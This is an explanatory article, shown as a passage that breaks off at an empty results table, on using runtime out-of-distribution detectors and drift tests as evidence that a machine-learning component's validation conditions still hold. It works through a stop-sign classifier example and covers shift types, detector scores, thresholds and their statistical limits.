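# Runtime Out-of-Distribution Detection as Evidence That Validation Conditions Still Hold

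## What does a validation result assume about later use?

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of methods for flagging inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. A detector runs beside the model while the system is in use, scores each input or batch of inputs for unfamiliarity, and raises an alarm when a score passes some threshold. Safety engineers are interested in these methods because a learned model, such as an image classifier, has no specification that a reviewer could check line by line. Most knowledge of its reliability comes from tests done in one period and in a limited number of places, so anyone who relies on the results later has to assume that the test conditions still hold.

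### From a test set to a claim about the road

Developers use an assurance argument, also called a safety case, to explain why they think a system is safe enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) follows the international standard in defining it as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim and contains the evidence and explicit assumptions behind it. In practice the argument is usually a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and test reports, analyses and expert judgements at the ends of the branches. Regulators have begun to build on safety cases. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as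 built around a safety-case approach.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show how a test result enters the tree. A car has to stop at stop signs, and a component classifies each camera image as showing a stop sign or not. The component is intended for use on public streets in Germany. The dangerous error is a miss, where the component reports with confidence that there is no sign and the car drives through. The developers set a limit on the probability of a miss, say 0.002. They collect a representative sample of German street images with stop signs that the component has not seen before, and count the misses. From the count they compute an upper confidence bound on the miss probability. If the bound is below the limit, they claim that the component meets its target on the road.

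The confidence bound accounts for chance in sampling. A hundred images may happen to be easy ones, but a hundred thousand are very unlikely to be. The bound does not account for images that came from the wrong source. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes statistical sufficiency, which requires enough data, from distributional validity, which requires data that matches later use. More data from the same source improves only the first.

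A classifier's measured accuracy depends on the mix of inputs used to test it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the actual German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%.

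### The stationarity assumption

Some notation makes the assumption exact. Let x be an input, here a camera image, and let y be the correct answer: "stop sign" if the image shows a stop sign that the car has to obey, and "none" otherwise. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability that testing produces a particular image together with a particular correct answer. This distribution is what the phrase "validation conditions" means. Let q(x,y) be the corresponding distribution during use. For a model f, the failure rate that the test estimates is

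R(p) = Σ p(x,y) · 1[f(x) ≠ y],

where the sum runs over all pairs of image and answer, and the last term is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The failure rate in use, R(q), is the same sum with q in place of p. (The miss rate of the stop-sign component is a sum of this kind over images with stop signs only.) Since the model is the same in both, the test result carries over if

q(x,y) = p(x,y) for every x and y.

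This equality is the stationarity assumption. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) starts from the same premise, that performance should match the validation figure if the distribution stays the same but can collapse if it changes.

A safety claim does not strictly need equality. If use drifts towards easier images, the failure rate falls and nobody is harmed. Cobb and Van Looveren call a shift "malicious" only if it worsens the model's performance. But a developer who no longer claims equality needs other evidence that the change was harmless, because the old test report cannot provide it.

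Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, are unusually explicit about the assumption. They calculate how much confidence a record of past decisions can give in a self-driving car's safety monitor. Their model treats each decision as an independent draw from a stable pattern of use under fixed operating conditions, such as one software version on dry urban streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. They restrict their results to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the environment. They also found that when an assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent, worst-case confidence at first rose with the number of failure-free decisions, then fell back towards zero as the run continued, because a long spell of benign conditions can give even an unreliable system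 a clean record.

The same assumption appears outside driving. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) includes a separate claim that an AI system's error rate will not drift past a set limit during deployment. The claim is supported by continued training during deployment, without a detector. According to the paper, this support fails where a few errors could do great harm.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

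A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

The joint distribution of images x and classes y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x), where p(x) is the frequency of each image and p(y|x) is the probability of each class given the image. It can also be factored as p(y)p(x|y), where p(y) is the frequency of each class and p(x|y) is the distribution of images within each class. Each standard type of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same product unchanged.

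Covariate shift means that q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). Suppose the developers collected their test images between April and September, and the car then drives through winter, when low sun, dusk and snow on the verges become common. The correct answer for any particular image is still the same as it would have been in summer.

Under label shift, q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, a new route planner might send the car past twice as many stop signs, with the signs and their surroundings looking the same as before. The miss rate per stop sign does not change, because it depends only on what stop-sign images look like. But the number of misses per thousand kilometres doubles, so an argument with a per-kilometre target can fail while one with a per-sign target still holds.

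Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for a given input, so that q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). In the pure case, the distribution of inputs stays the same, q(x) = p(x). For example, a legislature might amend the traffic code so that a stop sign with a certain supplementary plate binds only lorries. The streets and the camera images would stay the same, but for a passenger car the correct answer for some images would change from "stop sign" to "none".

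*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle. If every image determines its label with certainty, a change in class frequencies leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so it is also a covariate shift. If some images are ambiguous, the same change can alter p(y|x). Suppose a blurred red patch is four times as common in images with a stop sign as in images without one. If 10% of images contain a stop sign, Bayes' rule gives an image with this patch a 31% chance of containing one. If the share rises to 20%, the chance rises to 50%, even though the signs and cameras have not changed.

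Papers in this field use different names for the same kinds of shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* uses "prior probability shift" for label shift, while *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) uses "target shift" for label shift and "population drift" for covariate shift. Cobb and Van Looveren use "concept shift" for any change in the relation between x and y, whether or not the inputs also change. The usage in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) is the most likely to mislead. The paper gives the usual formula for label shift but illustrates it with a new class that appears in the data and moves the boundary between the old ones. A new class brings images of a kind the model never had a label for, whereas a change in the frequency of stop signs brings no new kind of image. A detector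 could be good at detecting one of these changes and useless for the other, and someone who read only that it "detects label shift" would not know which one it could detect. In what follows, label shift means a change in the frequencies of known classes, and an input from a new class is an out-of-distribution input.

In practice, several types of shift usually occur together. Over one winter, images may get darker, more delivery vans may be on the road, and a revised traffic code may take effect. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* reports the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is insufficient for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that arises when one follows the other. The individual types are still useful because they group changes by the evidence that could reveal them.

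### Staying inside the operational design domain

Developers of driving systems already state where a system may work by defining its operational design domain, or ODD. This is the set of operating conditions they designed the system for, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Aviation has adopted the idea too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes a closely similar definition from the European aviation safety agency for machine-learning components. For the stop-sign component, the ODD is public streets in Germany, perhaps with limits on weather and speed. Parts of its boundary are easy to check, since a GPS position is enough to establish that the car has crossed into France.

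A test result may no longer apply to a car even if the car has never left its ODD. The ODD is a set of situations that may occur, while the validation conditions are a distribution, which also specifies how often each situation occurs. Wiesbrock's two testers both stayed within a domain of cats and dogs, but their results differed by eight percentage points.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build a method around this difference. They divide the ODD into situations, so that rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight of them, and they estimate the component's reliability separately in each. Leaving aside their treatment of uncertainty, the overall figure is a weighted sum:

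overall failure rate = Σ (share of use in situation s) × (failure rate in situation s).

If a fleet moves from commuter traffic to night deliveries, the shares of the eight situations change, and so does the total, even though all eight were already on the list. The method still assumes stationarity, because it treats the failure rate within each situation as roughly constant over time, but this assumption is narrower and easier to examine.

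An ODD can also contain inputs that the model never properly learned. Hodge and colleagues point out that a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign with only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may still fail to recognize it. Dario and colleagues note that familiar data can also lie outside the ODD. If the ODD is limited to Germany, for example, a French stop sign is outside it but looks much like a German one. The amended traffic code in the earlier example changes the correct answers, but a check on the ODD would not detect this because the car is still on the same roads, in the same weather and at the same speeds.

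### Two uses of a detector

Checking the ODD therefore leaves part of the stationarity assumption unsupported, and some engineers look to runtime detection for the missing support. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that an assurance argument connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence is valid, and that runtime assurance record whether those assumptions still hold. Hodge and colleagues make the somewhat stronger claim that monitoring ensures that design-time assumptions remain valid. This overstates what monitoring can do, since a monitor can at most report that an assumption has failed.

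Applied to an out-of-distribution detector, the proposal is an inference from the absence of alarms. The component met its target under p(x,y). If use had moved away from p(x,y) in a way that matters, the detector would probably have raised an alarm. It has raised none, so the component still meets its target. The inference depends mainly on the premise about what the detector would have done, which needs examining because p(x,y) covers images and correct answers jointly, while the detector receives only the images.

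*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the inference in which that premise is much stronger. The component under test recognises traffic cones at construction sites. A monitor checks the video in ten-frame windows and counts a violation whenever the component misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence in the safety claim rises gradually while there are no violations and drops at once when there is one. This is reasonable because the monitor measures errors directly, using the true position of every cone, which is available because the whole test runs in a simulator. On a real road, an out-of-distribution detector has no such ground truth, and the absence of alarms shows only that the inputs were familiar by the detector's own measure.

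The same software has a more modest use, which is rejecting individual strange inputs. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes an out-of-distribution monitor. When an input falls outside the expected range, the system can respond before a doubtful output affects the vehicle's behavior. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* places the two uses in different branches of its argument, with catching single inputs that are likely to cause errors among the design measures and noticing a shift in the distribution among the measures for operation.

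Rejecting single inputs requires less of the detector than providing evidence that validation conditions still hold. False alarms do some harm, but each correct alarm removes a risk, and a missed strange image leaves the car about as exposed as it would be without a detector, provided that nobody has relaxed another safeguard because of the detector. When the absence of alarms serves as evidence, a missed change does further harm, because the lack of an alarm is taken as confirmation that conditions still hold. Kläs and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend advanced out-of-scope detectors as a "last line of defense" but consider it questionable to give them a number in a quantitative argument, since nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope.

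## How do runtime detectors decide that something is unfamiliar?

A detector for single inputs gives each input x a score u(x), which should be higher for less familiar inputs, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold t. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that score above t, and the miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score at or below t. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

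To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as t varies. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Many papers also report FPR95, which is the miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5%. The name is confusing because these papers count familiar inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" is an unfamiliar input that the detector let through. FPR95 appears below as a miss rate.

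Most scores reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A typical image classifier first turns the image into a list of several hundred numbers, its features h(x). From these the last layer computes one number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p̂(c|x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The hat marks the model's own estimate, which may be far from the true p(y|x).

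### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score as a baseline. It uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the model considers most likely:

u(x) = 1 − max_c p̂(c|x).

The detector's score is one minus the classifier's highest class probability, so developers don't need to fit anything besides the classifier. If the stop-sign component gives an image a probability of 0.99 for "stop sign", the score is 0.01. If it gives 0.55 for "stop sign" and 0.45 for "none", the score is 0.45.

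This score, the probability the model assigns to its top label, measures how undecided the model is between the labels it knows, not how strange the image is. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network's average confidence was 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the network was usually even more confident about real digits. A high probability therefore doesn't show that an input is familiar, but comparing it with the probabilities for familiar inputs helps detect unfamiliar ones.

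Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose one image produces the logits 10 and 2, and another produces 5 and −3. The difference is 8 both times, so both images get a maximum probability of 0.9997. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size. With their temperature parameter set to 1, it is

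E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c).

The first image has an energy of about −10 and the second of about −5, so the second counts as less familiar. This score also needs no fitting. In a real pair from the paper's experiments, a photograph of a familiar kind and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of the training inputs, so low energy should mean that an input is common, with high p(x). This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax probabilities. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits would change its energy but not the loss. Trained networks do tend to give familiar images larger logits, but the loss does not require it.

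The measured gain also depends on the metric. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on six other image sets. At a 5% false alarm rate, the average miss rate fell from 51% with the softmax score to 33% with the energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. *TriScore* (2026) identifies another weakness, which is that some classes receive larger logits than others whatever the image. It corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

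### Distances in feature space

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far the features of an input lie from the features of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how widely the training features spread in each direction. After training the classifier, the developers run the training images through it once more. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. At runtime the detector computes the distance to the nearest class:

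u(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the deviations. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 0.09 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 36 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5.

One method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, with all clouds the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on real features and found that they were not normally distributed. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. The developers store the feature vector of every training image, divided by its length. At runtime, the detector scales the new image's feature vector the same way, computes its distance to every stored vector, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used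 k = 50. Approximate methods can do this search in milliseconds, even for very large collections.

On a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 29% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate, and the Mahalanobis score missed 38%. Results varied widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis score missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of scenes from the Places365 collection, while the nearest-neighbour score missed 28% and 48%. A developer who had tested only on house numbers would have picked the Mahalanobis score, which misses most of the scenes.

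The features matter as much as the distance. When Sun and colleagues retrained the network with a loss that draws images of the same class together in feature space, the average miss rate of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 29% to 11%.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither family of score measures whether an input came from another distribution. Scores based on logits reflect whether the model is unsure which known label to assign, and scores based on features reflect whether the input's features are far from those of the training set. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes, so a new object may well have features close to those of the training set, especially when the object resembles the training data.

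### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. The developers train it on familiar images only, and at runtime the detector computes how far the rebuilt image x̂ is from the original:

u(x) = ‖x − x̂‖².

Reconstruction-based detection relies on the premise, which *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) states for anomaly detection in general, that a model trained only on normal data will rebuild normal patterns more accurately than abnormal ones. The score measures how well the compression that works for familiar images works for a new one, and it requires no labels or classifier.

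In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) used reconstruction quality to detect unfamiliar conditions in simulated street scenes. They froze a network that labels each pixel of a scene and added a second output that learned to rebuild the input image. The training data were 2,392 images of dawn. They then tested it on dawn images from other routes, and on fog, rain, night and other conditions. Reconstruction quality, measured in decibels (higher is better), was mostly between 18 and 22 for dawn and mostly between 13 and 20 for the other conditions. An image between 18 and 20 decibels could have come from either group.

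The premise that autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly can also fail outright. In *Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021), autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed images of house numbers almost perfectly because they had learned to copy any input. Regularisation is meant to prevent this, but it did not help. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) had already concluded that reconstruction error alone is insufficient to measure novelty, and added a distance between the compressed codes.

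### Rule checks on metadata

A rule check compares a recorded quantity, such as GPS position, time of day or speed, with a limit set by an engineer. The rule isn't learned from data, and an alarm is easy to interpret. It might mean, for example, that the car has left Germany. Errors come from the sensor or the software around it. Hodge and colleagues mention a module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A temperature rule that uses this module's output could fail in ordinary weather.

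Rule checks and learned scores tend to miss different things. A GPS rule catches a border crossing even where the streets resemble those in the training images. A learned score can catch mud covering half the lens, which makes the images unlike anything in the training set but leaves position, time and speed within their limits. A rule covers only a condition that somebody thought of and that a sensor can record. A learned score can in principle respond to any visible difference, but nobody can list in advance which differences will trigger it. Its alarms also give the operator much less to go on, because they report unusual features without identifying a fault to repair.

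### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold from familiar data alone, because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They might take 1,000 images from the same source as the training data, compute the score of each, sort the scores in ascending order and set t to the 950th score. About 5% of later familiar images will then raise an alarm, if they come from the same distribution. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives the rule for any false alarm rate α, which is to sort the n scores in ascending order and take the one at position n(1 − α).

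This procedure sets the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. The miss rate depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, as the examples of house numbers and scenes showed.

Even the false alarm rate can be higher than intended if a developer sets the threshold using scores from the training images. A network fits those images more closely than new ones, so the threshold will be too low. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measured this effect for its detectors and found 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, which would raise a nominal 5% rate to almost 10%.

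For years, researchers working on detection treated the choice of threshold as a detail. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, found no earlier study of the general problem for monitors of neural networks. They built 24 monitors by combining three image sets, two network designs and four scores, including maximum softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance. They tested each monitor against nine threats in turn, among them new classes, blurred images and deliberate attacks. The monitors had to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input was unfamiliar. The experiment compared four choices of data for tuning the threshold: familiar data alone, familiar data plus examples of the threat the monitor would face, familiar data plus examples of other threats, and all of these together.

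Tuning the threshold on examples of the threat the detector would later face worked best, and examples of other threats did not make up for not knowing the right one. Dang and colleagues advise developers who do not know which threat to expect to use only familiar data, and to choose the threshold that best balances the share of wrong predictions rejected against the share of correct ones accepted. This requires labels, which developers have for their validation data. A threshold chosen this way did better than the customary 5% rule on measures that weigh both kinds of error. Dang and colleagues conclude that the high AUROCs in earlier work suggest that a good threshold exists, but that a developer who has not seen the threat may be unable to find it.

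Later work has not removed this difficulty. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, places the threshold where it best separates the model's correct predictions from its errors on validation data, much as Dang and colleagues did with familiar data. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) sets a new threshold for every incoming batch, choosing the cut that makes the scores within each side as similar as possible. This needs no labels, but the rule on its own always splits a batch in two, even when every input is familiar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* also calibrates on the incoming stream, after estimating an upper limit on the share of outliers in it. Thresholds that follow the stream may well suit rejecting single inputs, but they are less suited to monitoring validation conditions,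 because a threshold that moves with the data no longer marks a fixed distance from the data used in validation.

### How many alarms are real?

A false alarm rate of 5% sounds tolerable until one asks how many of the alarms are real. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is novel and that the detector catches 80% of novel inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 familiar inputs, which makes 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

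80 / (80 + 49,995) ≈ 0.16%,

or about one in 626. For a camera that delivers ten images per second, this detector would raise an alarm every two seconds on average, nearly always for nothing. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to bring the false alarm rate down to 0.008%, or one familiar image in 12,500, without losing any detections.

The AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares one unfamiliar input with one familiar input as though both were equally common. Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that it is not ideal when the two differ greatly in frequency, and also reported a measure that takes the frequencies into account. Engineers can require alarms on several successive frames before the system reacts, which removes isolated false alarms. But successive frames are alike, so a harmless shadow that raises an alarm in one frame is likely to raise another in the next.

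The calculation concerns what an alarm is worth. What an assurance argument may conclude when there is no alarm is a separate problem.

### Comparing windows of inputs

The distribution of inputs can change without producing any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 10% of the validation images for the stop-sign component show empty country roads. These images all score below 0.2, every other image scores above 0.2, and the threshold is 0.9. Over a year the fleet takes on more rural routes, and the share of country roads rises to 30%. Every image is still of a kind that the developers had in their data. The single-input detector raises fewer alarms, because fewer images come from the busy streets that cause its false alarms. If those streets look as they did before, its alarm rate falls from 5% to 3.9%.

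A window test can detect this because it compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, here the validation images. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, describe the common scheme, which is to choose the two batches, summarise each, compute how much the summaries differ, and convert the difference to a standard scale, such as a p-value. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both batches came from the same distribution.

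The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for single numbers, such as detector scores. For each value s, let F_ref(s) be the share of reference scores that are no higher than s, and F_rec(s) the same share for the recent scores. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max_s |F_rec(s) − F_ref(s)|.

In the example, 10% of the reference scores and 30% of the recent ones lie below 0.2, so in large samples the gap is 0.20. If nothing has changed, the distribution of D in large samples does not depend on how the scores are distributed, so the test can give a p-value for any continuous score.

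The test uses only the scores, so D would have stayed near zero if the country roads had replaced other images with the same scores. An engineer can instead test every feature separately, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. Hinder and colleagues note that this still misses changes in how features occur together. For example, rain at night could become far more common while rain and darkness each stay as common as before.

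Training a second classifier avoids having to choose the number in advance. The engineer labels all reference images "old" and all recent images "new", trains the classifier on part of them, and tests it on the rest. If it does clearly better than chance, the two batches must differ in some way. With equal numbers of old and new images, the best possible classifier in the country-road example would label every country road "new" and everything else "old". It would be right for 30% of the new images and 90% of the old ones, or 60% overall. That accuracy is too low to classify single images reliably, but over 400 test images it is four standard deviations above chance.

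Cobb and Van Looveren favour this kind of test because the engineer does not have to know beforehand what sort of difference to look for. But the classifier limits which differences the test can find. D3, an example described by Hinder and colleagues, uses logistic regression, which can separate the batches only by a weighted sum of the features. A more flexible classifier can find subtler differences but usually needs more data.

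Pooling also helps when scores are too noisy to judge single inputs. When Sämann and Gross averaged their reconstruction scores over 50 frames, or ten seconds of driving, the scores for dawn no longer overlapped with those for the other conditions. This is encouraging but rests on little data, because the 1,775 dawn images in the test make only about 35 non-overlapping windows and all come from a simulator.

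### How long should the window be?

A longer window can reveal a smaller change, but it takes longer to fill. With a very large reference batch and m independent recent images, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level requires a gap of about 1.36/√m. For 50 images that is 0.19, so the test would catch the rise from 10% to 30% only about half the time. With 200 images the required gap is 0.10, and the test would almost never miss that rise. Halving the change quadruples the number of images needed, so a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 4,600 images just to match the required gap.

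The images also have to be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. If only one image per minute counts, collecting 4,600 images takes 77 hours of driving. For a while after a sudden fault, a long window will still contain mostly images from before the fault, which make the difference harder to detect.

Repeated testing complicates the false alarm rate. A test that runs once a day on fresh images at the 5% level will raise a false alarm on about 18 days a year. If the window slides forward by one image at a time, successive tests share nearly all their data and usually give the same result. Cobb and Van Looveren found in simple experiments that the ordinary threshold then produces false alarms orders of magnitude less often than its nominal limit allows. The detector is therefore stricter than its operator intended and misses changes it could have caught. Conformal test martingales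 are one way to control errors when testing continues indefinitely.

To provide evidence about validation conditions, a detector has to keep its reference batch fixed. Many drift detectors instead compare the latest window with the one just before it. Suppose country roads make up 10% of the validation data and their share rises by one percentage point a month. Such a detector would compare 10% with 11%, then 11% with 12%, and might never find a significant difference. A detector that always uses the validation data as its reference would be comparing 10% with 30% after twenty months.

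Comparing new data with a fixed reference set can also trigger alarms about expected changes. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that classifies animals by day and by night. Any batch from a single night differs from a reference set that contains both, so an accurate test will raise an alarm every night, and an unexpected change will be hard to distinguish from the expected ones. They suggest including the context, here the time of day, in the test so that it detects only differences that the context does not explain.

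In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) call drift detection ill-posed, partly because of problems like these. In their example, the mean of a measurement rises in steps from 0 to about 10 over 100 time units. To compare the beginning with the end, a detector has to split the record somewhere. If it splits in the middle, as is common, each half mixes many stages, and the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5. A split near the start represents the start well but the end badly, and a split near the end does the reverse. The right place to split depends on how the process changed, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. An alarm therefore shows that two batches differ, but those batches depend partly on how the engineer chose to split the record. In practice, nobody has a list of true changes to check the alarm against, either.

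They also compared 22 methods on 11 data streams, such as electricity prices and weather records. A random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) retrained at regular intervals on all past data did about as well as the best methods designed for changing streams. The type of classifier often mattered more than whether the method detected drift. These results are a good reason not to base a retraining schedule on drift alarms. They are less relevant to assurance, where the engineer wants to know whether an old test result still applies, and retraining the model would make that result obsolete.

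Hinder and colleagues worry less about where to cut, citing theoretical work in which the chance of picking a cut that hides a change completely is practically zero. The two views are compatible because a bad cut usually shrinks a difference without eliminating it, and a smaller difference takes more data to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a point in drift detection, and would like detectors to describe where and how the data changed as well as when.

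Whether this week's images and the validation images come from the same distribution is a well-defined statistical question, so "ill-posed" seems too strong for a test against validation data. The engineer also does not have to guess when the change began. The result still depends on the length of the recent window. In the animal example, a one-hour window raises an alarm every night, while a 24-hour window avoids those alarms but may average away a two-hour camera fault. A report that "the inputs have not drifted" is incomplete without the window, the reference batch and the smallest change the test could have detected.

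## How well do detectors recognise novel inputs that resemble the training data?

Papers on detection usually report results separately for novel inputs that resemble the training data and for those that do not. OpenOOD, a widely used collection of image benchmarks, assigns each test set to a near or a far group. Near-OOD images are semantically or visually closer to the known classes, and far-OOD images differ from them more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes include cats, dogs and trucks, the near sets show other animals and everyday objects, and the far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of surface textures.

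The same images can be closer to one network's training data than to another's. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured the distances between image collections with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, and sorted the collections into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers were in the middle group for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but in the far group for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of objects and animals.

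Near inputs matter most for safety because little else will catch them. Suppose a road worker holds up a stop paddle, and no training image contained one. The picture is sharp and well lit, and the rest of it shows an ordinary German street. If the stop-sign component assigns "none" a probability of 0.99, the car drives on. Position, time and speed are all within their limits, and an engineer who skims the logs will see a valid image and a high-confidence output. By contrast, a simple image-quality check could also find mud on the lens, which is a far input. A car's camera nearly always points at a street, so much of what is new will appear in a familiar setting.

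### Features that the classifier never needed

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure something other than novelty, and they ran experiments to find out where the errors come from. They trained a network on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of images correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

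A network trained on both cats and dogs can tell them apart well. But a network trained only to separate cats from airplanes and trucks can rely on features such as fur and ears, which vehicles lack but dogs share. Its training does not reward keeping the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If those features are missing, a score computed from the logits cannot distinguish the two either, because the last layer computes the logits from the features that remain.

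To measure this loss on a larger scale, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features to separate ImageNet images from novel ones, using labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still made errors on the harder novel sets, and Li and colleagues treat these errors as unavoidable for any method that uses those features. The experiment tested only flat boundaries, however, and a curved one might separate more. But in a comparison of twelve models on novel classes chosen to be close to ImageNet, the best of six standard scores always did worse than the linear classifier.

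Even when the features contain the difference, a detector has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues used the novel images to help choose a smaller set of directions, then computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions only. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the 32 directions that worked best for the near classes made detection of textures, plants and animals clearly worse. A developer who does not know what kind of novelty to expect therefore cannot know which directions to keep.

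Scores based on the logits are also less reliable when familiar images are ambiguous or novel ones look clear-cut. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be correct and the network's confidence is low. Scores based on confidence separated these familiar images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores were also close to chance on pictures of striped surfaces, which were new to the network but received the same confidence as familiar images.

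Across 14 networks, logit scores missed over 60% of novel images on average at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the scores missed more than 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, which is no better than flagging 5% of inputs at random.

### Results on current benchmarks

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty detectors on OpenOOD. The table shows five of them applied to an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. SCALE is a newer method that rescales the network's internal activations before scoring. The near sets contain object classes that ImageNet lacks, and the far sets include textures and wildlife photographs.

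| Detector | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Familiar images rejected when 95% of near images are caught | The same for far images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
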